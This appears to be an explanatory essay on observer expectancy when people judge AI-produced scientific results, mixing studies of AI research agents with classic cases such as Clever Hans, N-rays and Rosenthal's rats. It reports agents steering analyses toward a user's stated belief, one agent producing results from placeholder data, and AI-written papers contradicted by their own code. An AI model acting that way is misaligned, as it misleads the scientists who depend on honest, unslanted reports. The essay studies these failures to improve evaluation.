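# Observer Expectancy in the Human Evaluation of AI-Generated Scientific Results

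## What observer expectancy is, and who judges AI-produced research

Observer expectancy is the influence of an observer's expectations on what they see, record or conclude. Psychologists have observed it mainly in people who run experiments, and several standard research methods, including the double-blind drug trial, exist to limit it. AI systems now carry out large parts of many studies, and the people who judge the results also have expectations.

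Suppose a political scientist believes that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. She explains her hypothesis to an AI research agent and asks it to test the hypothesis with data from an international survey. These agents carry out several steps of a study, such as coding, analysis and writing, with little supervision. Fifteen minutes later she has a report with a negative effect, a small p-value, sensible control variables and code that runs. She expected this result. She skims the methods, finds nothing odd and starts on the paper.

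The scientist is fictional, but the agent's behaviour is based on an experiment. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same survey data and the same question about immigration and welfare. They gave some agents an anti-immigration persona and others a pro-immigration one, each a single paragraph stating a belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any to reach a particular answer. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration lowers support for the welfare state, while the pro-immigration agents tended to report that it raises support. A colleague with the opposite conviction could therefore have received an equally clean confirmation of the opposite claim.

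The persona was part of the agents' standing instructions, which is a stronger influence than a hunch mentioned in a request. Miao and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which directional framing alone changed the estimates only modestly. It is still unclear how often an ordinary request has this effect.

### Two forms of the effect

An observer can change the thing observed. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic because his questioners unintentionally relaxed when his hoof-taps reached the right number. An observer can also leave the thing unchanged but misread it, record it wrongly, or pick whichever of several readings looks right.

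When a scientist analyzes a finished survey, her expectations should only be able to bias the results through misreading and selection, because recorded data can't react to her. If she hands the analysis to an AI agent, her words go into the system that chooses the variables and the model, so her belief can also alter the result before she sees it. She then reads the report with the same belief in mind.

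Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, favour and recall information that fits one's existing beliefs, explains much of the misreading. It also occurs outside research, for example when a voter reads a newspaper. It starts from one's own belief, whereas an observer can act on an expectation that someone else has just supplied, as students did in a well-known experiment with rats they were told were bright or dull.

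Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to overlook evidence against it. It can occur even when the person has no opinion about the result. The political scientist showed automation bias if she would have skimmed a report of a positive effect just as quickly. If she would have searched that report for a bug, she showed observer expectancy, because her view of immigration affected how closely she checked.

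The subject's own expectations are a separate influence, as when a patient feels better after a sugar pill because they expect to, whatever the doctor thinks. This distinction is somewhat less clear with AI agents. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, held numerical data fixed and changed only the scenario around them, using cases from medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. Across twelve comparisons, the agents more readily affirmed a proposition when they already rated it as likely. Some also searched longer or chose different specifications. An agent can thus bring a prior that the user never wrote and that appears in neither the task description nor the record of decisions.

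### From question to accepted result

A person's expectation can first enter through the prompt, because scientists usually arrive with an idea. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) classified more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. People developing a specific research question typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, scientists brought a specific question in about 35% of the messages about ideas, brought an existing idea to refine in 36%, and asked the AI to propose something in 23%. A request to strengthen one's own hypothesis reveals the hoped-for answer, which a question need not do.

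The next stage is analysis, where almost any dataset offers forking paths, the many defensible choices that can lead to different conclusions, such as which outcome to use, which countries to keep, and what to adjust for. Each agent in the immigration experiment worked through ten rounds of ten statistical models. After the first round the two groups had nearly identical results, and the gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, according to their notes, two agents with opposite personas ran essentially the same simple regression, found the same negative association, and responded in different ways that a careful statistician could defend. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and proposed controls to remove them.

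At the end, each agent selected one of its hundred models to report, and that model was closer to the persona's belief than the average model of the last round. A smaller gap between the personas remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes. The scientist can add further selection by rerunning only the analyses whose results she dislikes, at a couple of dollars each.

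The report presents one model with its justification and omits the other ninety-nine, which are recorded only in a log, if at all. Whoever writes or edits the report can also let an expectation influence it, by calling a weak effect "consistent with" the hypothesis or by moving an awkward check to an appendix.

Review is the last stage at which expectancy can enter, and Miao and colleagues tested what reviewers could catch. Their experiment covered four questions; the other three concerned coffee and health, social media and adolescent mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 analyses for major methodological errors, without knowing that an AI had done the work. They read structured summaries about as detailed as a typical publication. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), a majority of the three reviewers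 found no such error. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the full 160 analyses (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas.

The human reviewers agreed only loosely with one another, so a single verdict in that study deserves little weight. But most of the analyses were defensible individually, so poor reviewing is probably not the main explanation. The bias came from the choice of which analysis to report, and a summary of that analysis does not show how it was selected.

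### Who the evaluators are

An evaluator is the person who decides whether to accept a research result. The first evaluator is usually the scientist who set the task. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that these agents cannot be authors because they cannot bear moral responsibility. The scientist must therefore oversee the agent, disclose its contribution and answer for the work.

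This scientist knows the prompt and can often open the code, but it is much harder for her to see the analyses that the agent could have run and did not. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a data-analysis question, showed them AI-generated analyses and then asked again. In the baseline condition, people saw a single analysis with an extreme result, chosen from the many that the data allowed. When they saw several alternatives, they relied less on the extreme result and ended closer to the middle of the range. Increasing the number of alternatives from three to nine had little further effect. When participants were asked what they would try next, they rarely named a specific alternative of their own. This suggests that access to the agent's steps is a weak protection when nobody displays the steps it did not take.

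Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Scientists may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, for example by testing code themselves. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), 许 reported that about 45% of the 251 scientists who also answered a survey said the time needed for checking limits the tool's value.

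Outside reviewers have less information. They read a manuscript, perhaps with code and data attached, and seldom learn what the prompt said, how many runs came before the reported one or what the author hoped to find. Some now also use AI to help them review. More than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT study used it to assess manuscripts, according to 许, although many journals restrict or forbid the practice. That share may not hold for reviewers in general. It covers people who had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT, and it relies on an automatic classifier whose labels nobody checked against the messages.

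At AI companies, staff evaluate the results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still judge which ideas and results to pursue. They can in principle inspect prompts and logs that outsiders don't receive, so their difficulty is more likely to be the volume of work. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) rightly treats this figure as a measure of runtime, not discoveries, but it gives a rough idea of how much work each person might have to review. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*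 (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). An evaluator who relies on one general impression of the agents will misjudge one of these two kinds of task.

The fourth party is the AI judge, an AI model used to score or review research. It cannot accept a result on its own, because a person has to decide to rely on its score. Its advantage is that it can go through every file it receives, including logs that a human reviewer would never finish, but it cannot check files that nobody supplied. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the AI reviewer worked from the same kind of summary as the humans and agreed with the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses.

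### How people evaluate automated research in 2026

The amount of material is growing faster than the capacity to check it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. Respondents reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one system that writes complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 continuous hours. They conclude that AI can often produce plausible research outputs faster than it can show them to be correct.

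Signs of AI-assisted writing also appear in ordinary papers, including nearly 90% of biomedical papers published in December 2025, as 王 reported in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (2026). They appear in 78% of discussion sections and 58% of results sections. The estimate is based on words that language models favour, so it cannot show whether AI corrected a sentence or invented a finding.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, reviewed the tests used for AI systems that produce research, from literature reviews to complete studies. Some tests check the output, for instance by running the code against known answers. Others examine the process, ask people for ratings, or measure whether the output helps them. The review sorts the tests by the strength of the claim they can support. From weakest to strongest, the levels are surface plausibility, correctness on a defined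 task, competence visible in the process, performance calibrated against human judgement or usefulness, and a real scientific contribution. Most of the work they classify is at the second level, and they treat the top level as a direction for future tests.

Reading the paper is not enough to judge AI-produced research. AstaBench, a set of research tasks for AI agents, includes a test that compares each report with the agent's code and other files. In 16% of the criterion assessments, the paper appeared to meet the requirement but the code or files contradicted this. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, one coding agent produced results from unverified synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. That agent is now old, and the rate for current ones may be quite different, but an evaluator who reads only the finished text would still miss the problem.

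AI judges also need to be checked on each kind of scoring they do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge's agreement with experts on the overall quality of a text does not validate its scoring of citations or individual answers.

A benchmark usually has an answer key or a fixed rubric, which limits how much the evaluator's hopes can influence the judgment. A new scientific result has neither, so the evaluator has to rely partly on their own sense of what is likely. Zhang and colleagues compare evaluations by target, evidence, evaluator, scoring and limits of validity, but they don't list the evaluator's prior beliefs separately.

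### Expectations about the claim and about the source

Two expectations influence an evaluator reading an AI-produced report. The first is about the claim, such as a belief that immigration erodes support for welfare, or that it does not. An expected result is one that agrees with what the evaluator believed before seeing it. The second is about the source, such as a belief that AI agents are careful, or sloppy, or good at statistics and bad at theory. The evaluator forms this expectation from a source label, which is any information about whether a person or an AI produced the work.

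An evaluator's expectations about a result and opinion of AI can have opposite effects on their judgment. A chemist who distrusts AI may check an agent's unexpected result line by line but accept an expected one after a glance, because the answer looks right whoever wrote it. A colleague who admires the same agent may accept a surprising result that she would have sent back to a student.

Experiments have to separate an evaluator's expectation about the source from their expectation about the claim. Experimenters can measure the first by putting different source labels on identical text. To measure the second, they have to record what each evaluator believes, then present results that agree or disagree with that belief. Miao and colleagues did not tell their human reviewers that an AI had done the analyses, which removed the source label. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded beliefs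 in advance and showed everyone AI-generated work, so the source stayed constant. A comparison of acceptance rates for AI and human papers that does neither would mix the two expectations.

In practice, one can also strengthen the other. Evaluators often can't independently check whether an agent is reliable, and the easiest substitute is to notice how often its results make sense to them. An agent whose results follow its users' beliefs would do very well on that test. Each expected result would raise the scientist's trust in the agent, and she would then read its next report less closely.

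## Four cases in which scientists found what they expected

Most of the evidence about observer expectancy is older than AI. In 1904, a horse named Clever Hans was tapping out answers to questions in Berlin, and physicists in France were studying N-rays, a form of radiation that did not exist. Psychologists later deliberately induced the same kind of error in people testing rats, and it may also have affected historical measurements of physical constants. The expectation entered at a different point in each case, so a test that exposed one error could easily have missed another.

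### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, believed he had taught his horse Hans to count, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. Hans answered mostly by tapping a front hoof. In September 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had examined the horse with other experts, reported that they had found no tricks and none of the signals that trainers normally use. Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans in a tent in von Osten's courtyard.

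Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. He alternated the two so that the horse's tiredness or bad temper could not explain a difference. In one series, he held up numerals on cards that only Hans could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the numeral too, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

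When von Osten asked about cards that he himself could not see, Hans tapped 14 for an 8, 8 for a 4 and 17 for a 10. Every wrong answer in the run that Pfungst printed was too high, as one might expect if Hans kept tapping until he saw a signal to stop.

Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. (People often mistake these figures for the success rates with questioners who did and did not know the answer.) Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. Those who got poor results moved too early, too late or not at all.

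Observers read the taps correctly, since Hans did tap eight times for an eight. The error arose in the questioners' interaction with him, because they were unknowingly giving him the answer. Pfungst's test worked because it hid the answer from the questioner, and he had to hide it from everyone else in view as well. In a calendar test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates. His keeper was standing there, and the keeper later confirmed that he had known those four.

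Von Osten's own experiments had supported his theory that Hans could hear a question the questioner only spoke inwardly. When he blocked the sound, for example with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he let it through, all 28 were right, as he had predicted. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and got correct answers even with the sound blocked, and even when he did not speak the question inwardly. Von Osten's experiment had a comparison condition and a clear prediction, but he knew on every trial which answer his theory required, and the horse was watching him.

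A precaution that only partly worked also misled people. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them. He answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted all 39 as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signal.

### N-rays

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a prominent physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. The claim was plausible because physicists had discovered X-rays and several other forms of radiation in the preceding decade. According to Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, at least 30 papers confirmed the discovery in less than a year. Many skilled experimenters elsewhere could not detect the rays.

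To detect N-rays, observers sat in a dark room and judged by eye whether a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint looked slightly brighter when the rays fell on it. The difference was close to the limit of what anyone can see, and the observers usually knew whether the rays were on. They could therefore report what they expected to see without being dishonest.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited one of the laboratories in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts showed him a spark that supposedly dimmed when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He therefore offered to move his hand in and out of the beam while they called out the changes they saw on the screen. They never called the changes correctly, and they reported that the screen was brightening and darkening while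 his hand was still.

The best-known test concerned a prism that supposedly spread N-rays into a spectrum. An observer found the spectrum's bright bands by moving a thin phosphorescent line across it. Wood removed the prism in the dark, but Blondlot went on reporting the same pattern, according to APS's *Robert Wood debunks N-rays*. Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong all three times. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to see, but the clock face still looked clearer after Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same size.

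These tests are not equally strong. Two people guessing between left and right would have a one-in-eight chance of being wrong three times in a row. Wood also admitted that he arrived with doubts, so expectation could explain why he saw no brightening. The removal of the prism and the swapped file don't have this weakness, because they did not depend on Wood's eyesight and they hid the state of the apparatus from the people who claimed to see the effect.

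Blondlot's side also had photographs, which looked like objective evidence. Wood watched an operator make one by building up two images, one with the rays and one without, shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. The operator knew which image was which. Wood thought the operator might unconsciously have held the plate in place a fraction of a second longer for the image that should come out brighter, and he estimated that the spark itself varied by about 25% from moment to moment. He proposed a check using two sealed, identical-looking screens, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, and the other dry paper. One person would change the screens and record the changes, and a second would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place. Wood did not run this test, so his explanation of the photographs remained a conjecture.

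After the letter, confirmations almost stopped. Hines cites the historian Mary Jo Nye, who found that the French Academy received only one more in the following years. The agreement among the thirty earlier papers was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the observers all used the same kind of judgement by eye and knew what they were supposed to see.

### Rosenthal's rats and their critics

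Clever Hans and N-rays are famous partly because the errors were so large, which makes them a poor guide to how common such errors are. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied the problem more systematically by randomly assigning expectations to people and comparing the data they collected.

Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode had 12 psychology students each train five rats of the same strain to run a maze. They told six of the students that their rats were bred for maze-running, and told the other six to expect poor performance for genetic reasons. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports that the "bright" rats did better from the start, while some "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. Students with "bright" rats also said that they handled them more, and more gently. This suggests that the students changed the animals' behaviour, although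 they may also have scored it differently.

Rosenthal and Reed Lawson got a similar result in a second study using Skinner boxes, in which an animal learns to work a device for food. Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, gives p-values of .01 and .02 for the two studies, meaning that differences this large would be rare if the labels had no effect. The students in both studies wanted their rats to learn quickly so that they could finish the exercise. Those with "dull" rats got slow learning anyway, so what they expected seems to have mattered more than what they wanted. At the end of one study, Rosenthal told the students the truth. Those with "dull" rats found it interesting that he had fooled the others, but insisted that "our rat, however, was obviously really dull".

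Rosenthal also had student experimenters show people photographs of faces and ask them to rate how successful each person looked, from −10 to +10. He told some experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and others to expect −5, although the faces were neutral on average. In three experiments with 30 experimenters and about 375 subjects, every experimenter told to expect high ratings got a higher average than any told to expect low ones, even though they all read out the same instructions. John Adair and J. S. Epstein later played tape recordings of such experimenters to new subjects and got the same pattern, so tone of voice alone may be enough to influence the ratings.

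Early results can also create an expectation. In another experiment, the first two subjects were accomplices who gave some experimenters the ratings they expected and gave others the opposite. The experimenters who received the expected ratings then obtained ratings closer to their prediction from the four genuine subjects who followed.

Other psychologists were sceptical. *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021) recounts that T. X. Barber and colleagues failed to replicate the photograph study. In 1968 Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 studies of the effect and argued that most of them did not clearly show it. They thought students in some of the others might simply have misrecorded or invented data. They also distinguished the investigator, who designs a study, from the experimenter, who collects the data. Rosenthal's students were experimenters in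 this sense. Each had one prediction to confirm and no theory of their own at stake, which limits how far the results apply to a scientist testing a favourite idea.

Rosenthal replied that a nonsignificant replication does not show that an effect is absent, and that the failed replications together still pointed to a smaller effect. In 1978, Rosenthal and Rubin combined 345 studies in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*. Across eight research areas, the median share of results that were significant in the predicted direction was 39%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The median effect was 0.70 standard deviations, but the areas ranged from 0.14 for laboratory interviews to 1.73 for animal learning. They calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unpublished studies with no effect to make the combined result doubtful.

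That calculation makes it unlikely that no effect exists. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because journals are more likely to publish large and significant results. Doctoral dissertations are easier to find regardless of their results, and their median effect was 0.38, compared with 0.82 in the other studies. Studies with specific controls for cheating and recording errors had a median of 0.48. Many of the 345 studies also examined teachers or everyday situations rather than researchers collecting data.

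A later chapter from the US National Academies says the existence of expectancy effects is "no longer in serious doubt". The textbook chapter *The experimenter as a source of bias* lists the rat study among "zombie psychological effects" that survive because the story is too good, and notes that few people remember Barber and Silver's critique. These judgements are compatible because the case for expectancy effects depends on the larger body of studies, not on the rat study, which is weak evidence by itself. It compared only six students with six others, since five rats trained by the same student are not independent evidence. In the larger body of studies, more careful work tends to find smaller effects.

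Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried to replicate a well-known finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. They timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no such effect. In a second experiment, they told some experimenters to expect slower walking after the words and others to expect faster walking. The slowing appeared only with experimenters who expected it. Because sensors did the timing, the experimenters had probably influenced how people walked rather than mistimed them. But expecting faster walking did not produce the opposite effect, and Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' beliefs both played a part.

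In their main experiment, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a school that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, would soon show unusual intellectual growth. These children gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, mainly in the first and second grades. Stephen Raudenbush and A. S. Bryk later analysed 18 randomised replications and found that the effect was less likely when the teachers already knew the pupils. Many of the other children in the original experiment also improved, although nobody had predicted it, and the more they gained, the less favourably their teachers described them.

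### The history of physical constants

Measuring a constant such as the charge of the electron involves judgement, even though cues from the experimenter cannot change the charge and good instruments remove the need to judge a faint glow by eye. The physicist must still decide how large the remaining errors might be and when the apparatus works well enough to publish.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of several constants with later, more accurate ones. The later values fell outside the stated margins of error far more often than they should have. They likened this to the overconfidence psychologists find when they ask people to estimate an unknown quantity and give a range.

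The accepted value for the speed of light today is 299,792.458 kilometres per second. In 1926 Albert Michelson published a value of 299,796, which was about 4 too high. Between 1928 and 1941 several groups published values between roughly 299,768 and 299,778, which agreed closely with one another but were all too low. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for many years, gave 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4. His error was about four times that uncertainty. New methods after the Second World War exposed the mistake.

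Birge later suggested how this could happen. A precise experiment has many faults at first, and its early results may be far from the accepted value. The physicist finds and removes these faults one by one, and the results get closer. Once a result is near the accepted value, the search ends, although other faults may remain. Even if every correction is justified and every reading is honest, the published number will still be too close to the accepted value.

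The clustering does not prove Birge's account. Several of the groups used the same kind of electro-optical shutter to chop their light beams, and a flaw in a shared method would also produce wrong values that agree. The small error bars may also have another cause, since people can be overconfident without any particular number in mind. The errors were larger than physicists believed, and the data fit Birge's account, but they don't rule out these alternatives. Nobody hid the accepted value from the people doing the measuring, so we can't compare those who knew it with those who did not. Some physicists now blind themselves to the result until they finish the analysis, so they can't stop just because it matches the accepted value.

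Richard Feynman described one case in a 1974 graduation speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later published value was a little higher than the last until they settled at the right number. He said physicists had looked for errors when a result was too far above Millikan's and had looked less hard when it was close.

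The record supports part of Feynman's account. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was about 0.6% too low, although he claimed an accuracy of about 0.1%. Birge's recommended value was still about 0.7% too low in 1929, but by 1941 it was within 0.02% of the modern figure. In between, X-ray measurements of crystals had pointed to a higher charge, and new measurements of the viscosity of air had explained why Millikan's was low. The recommended value stayed about the same for more than a decade and then jumped, which does not match the small steps that Feynman described. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same wrong viscosity would also have agreed with Millikan without any psychological pressure. Feynman gave no evidence in the speech of what individual physicists had discarded or rechecked, so his explanation is best treated as an anecdote.

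### Four routes from expectation to result

Von Osten and probably Rosenthal's students cued their subjects, changing the behaviour they were measuring. This can happen only when the subject can respond to the observer, as a horse, a rat or a volunteer can. Automatic recording does not prevent it, as the walking experiment showed. Preventing it requires an observer who does not know the answer or has no contact with the subject.

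**Perceiving.** Blondlot and his colleagues saw changes in brightness that did not depend on the apparatus. This kind of error is most likely when the signal is faint and the observer knows what should be there. It is also hard for the observer to notice, because an imagined change can look the same as a real one.

**Recording.** Someone can perceive a result correctly and still write down something slightly different. The clearest example is a reading test of real and invented words that UK teachers gave to children in 2012, when the teachers knew the pass mark. *The experimenter as a source of bias* reports that too few scores fell just below the pass mark and too many just above it, which suggests that teachers had given some children an extra point or two. The pattern disappeared in 2014, when teachers did not know the pass mark in advance. The 2012 teachers probably hoped for a pass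 more than they expected one, but an expectation can affect a borderline score in the same way.

Scientists' expectations can affect when they stop looking for errors. Birge described this in physics, and the same textbook chapter describes it in trials of therapies, where researchers run further checks after a disappointing result but accept a positive one without them. Holtz sees it in the reaction to Rosenthal. He thinks psychologists of the 1960s knew how to replicate a study but did so only when a result went against their beliefs, and Rosenthal's was one of the few that did.

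Stopping early requires no contact with a subject and no misreading, and it can happen after the data are complete. Someone judging a finished report can therefore make this mistake more easily than the others. The political scientist who skimmed her agent's report may have stopped early, as Birge's physicist did.

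## When prior belief helps a judge and when it misleads

A scientist who checks a surprising result harder than an expected one may be right to do so, because what she already knows is also evidence, and if she ignored it she would believe too many strange claims. But she can take this too far, using a belief to judge the evidence and then counting that evidence as support for the belief. Probability theory helps to distinguish the two cases in principle, but they are harder to distinguish in the behaviour of real reviewers.

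### Why a surprising claim needs more evidence

Andrew Gelman and David Weakliem criticised some biology articles reporting that the ratio of sons to daughters differs by 4.3% for beautiful parents. Starvation and extreme deprivation shift the ratio by up to about 1%, and selective abortion has shifted it by up to 1.4% in some countries. A reader who knows these figures should doubt the 4.3% difference even before finding a fault in the method.

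Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before anyone sees the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

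Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% sure before she accepts a claim, which means odds of 19 to 1. If her prior odds are 4 to 1, a study with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 is enough. If they are 1 to 99, she needs a ratio of about 1,900. The surprising claim needs a likelihood ratio about 400 times as large, even though she holds both claims to the same final standard.

People who ignore a claim's prior plausibility can end up believing very odd things. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* describes an experiment in which people read about a weight-loss therapy that supposedly worked through psychic messages. Readers rated their belief that it worked at 63% on average when the article reported the results without mentioning how implausible the therapy was, and lower when the article discussed the implausibility.

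### Counting a belief twice

The political scientist who asked an AI agent about immigration and welfare might start out 80% sure of her hypothesis, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the agent would have reported a negative effect whether or not there was one, because she had told it what she believed. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her odds should still be 4 to 1 after reading it.

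Instead, she might reason that the report must be strong because it gets the answer right. If she credits it with a ratio of 4, her odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. The extra confidence comes entirely from her own belief, which she had already counted in the prior odds. After three such reports, she would be at 256 to 1, or 99.6%, without having learned anything about immigration.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not. The studies also used different methods. One compared different states, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students,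 the experimenters swapped which method produced which finding.

The students preferred whichever study agreed with them, regardless of its method. After reading both, each group held its original view more strongly, although two imperfect studies with opposite findings should roughly cancel out. People with different background beliefs can sometimes reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same result, so moving further apart in their views is not always a mistake. Lord and colleagues saw the students' main error as using the evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias", not as judging the studies in the light of their beliefs.

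A judge can legitimately use her belief about a claim to assess a study of it. Suppose she is 80% sure of the claim and thinks a laboratory has an even chance of being reliable. A reliable laboratory always gets the right answer, and an unreliable one is right half the time. If the laboratory reports what she expected, she should raise her estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 62%. If it reports the opposite, she should lower it to 29%. Two reports with identical methods sections can therefore deserve different ratings.

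The expected report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so her odds on the claim should rise from 4:1 to 12:1. She would be wrong to recalculate the ratio using the laboratory's new rating of 62%, which would raise her odds to almost 17:1. She raised that rating partly because she believed the claim, so she can't use the increase as fresh evidence for it.

### What a failed search for errors is worth

Evaluators often accept a result because they looked for mistakes and found none. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a result has a 75% chance of being right. If it is wrong, she has a 40% chance of finding the error. She looks and finds nothing. The probability that the result is right is now:

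0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.83

The 0.6 is her chance of missing an error. The calculation assumes that she never finds fault with a correct result. If she wrongly found fault with a fifth of correct results, finding nothing would bring her confidence that the result is correct to only 0.80.

If she skims the report and has a 10% chance of noticing an error, she should put the probability at 0.77. But she may overestimate how well she checked, and if she thinks she had a 90% chance, she will put it at 0.97. She is more likely to make this mistake when she expected the result, because a report that seems right gives her little reason to notice how quickly she read it.

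In practice, reviewers detect few errors. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for a leading emergency-medicine journal an invented trial of a migraine drug. It contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied failed to mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones. In a similar experiment at the *BMJ*, reviewers mentioned an average of about two of the eight inserted errors.

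These counts exclude any errors that reviewers noticed but did not write down. Reviewers also don't need to find every fault to reject a bad paper, and only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting the migraine trial. When a wrong result depends on a single mistake, though, the example's 40% chance of finding it seems too high. If the chance were 25%, an unsuccessful search would raise the evaluator's confidence only from 0.75 to 0.80.

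### Uneven scrutiny

Suppose an evaluator has fairly good beliefs about her field and reads 1,000 results. Of the 700 she expected, 140 (20%) are wrong, and of the 300 she did not expect, 120 (40%) are wrong. An unexpected result is twice as likely to be wrong, so she has a good reason to check it more carefully. She catches 70% of the errors among the unexpected results and 30% among the expected ones. For simplicity, assume that she accepts every correct result.

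| Errors caught: expected / unexpected | Wrong expected results accepted | Wrong unexpected results accepted | Total | Share favouring the prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 70% | 98 | 36 | 134 | 73% |
| 50% / 50% | 70 | 60 | 130 | 54% |
| 42% / 42% | 81 | 70 | 151 | 54% |

She accepts almost the same number of wrong results as an evaluator who catches half of the errors in each group. But 73% of the wrong results she accepts favour what she already believed, compared with 54% for the other evaluator.

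The last row shows why uneven checking is tempting. When time is limited, checking surprising results harder leaves fewer errors overall. If the share of errors caught is proportional to the time spent on each result, the uneven evaluator needs 16% less time than the one who catches half of the errors in each group. If she spread that time evenly, she would catch 42% of the errors in each group and accept 151 wrong results instead of 134.

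Whether this is worthwhile depends on what she does with the results. If she uses each one separately, the total number of errors probably matters most. If she combines many results to answer one question, the direction of the errors also matters, because errors in the same direction add up instead of partly cancelling. Wrong results she accepts also make her belief look better supported, which gives her a reason to check the next expected result less.

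She can avoid some of the harm by remembering how little she checked the expected results. Her checking reduced the proportion that were wrong from only 20% to 15% among the expected results, compared with 40% to 17% among the unexpected ones. It is reasonable to spend less time on an expected result, but not to treat it afterwards as thoroughly checked.

### Reviewers' ratings of identical methods

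Experiments on ordinary peer review have mostly tested whether reviewers rate the same study differently when its results change. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Almost all behaviourists denied that rewards had this effect.

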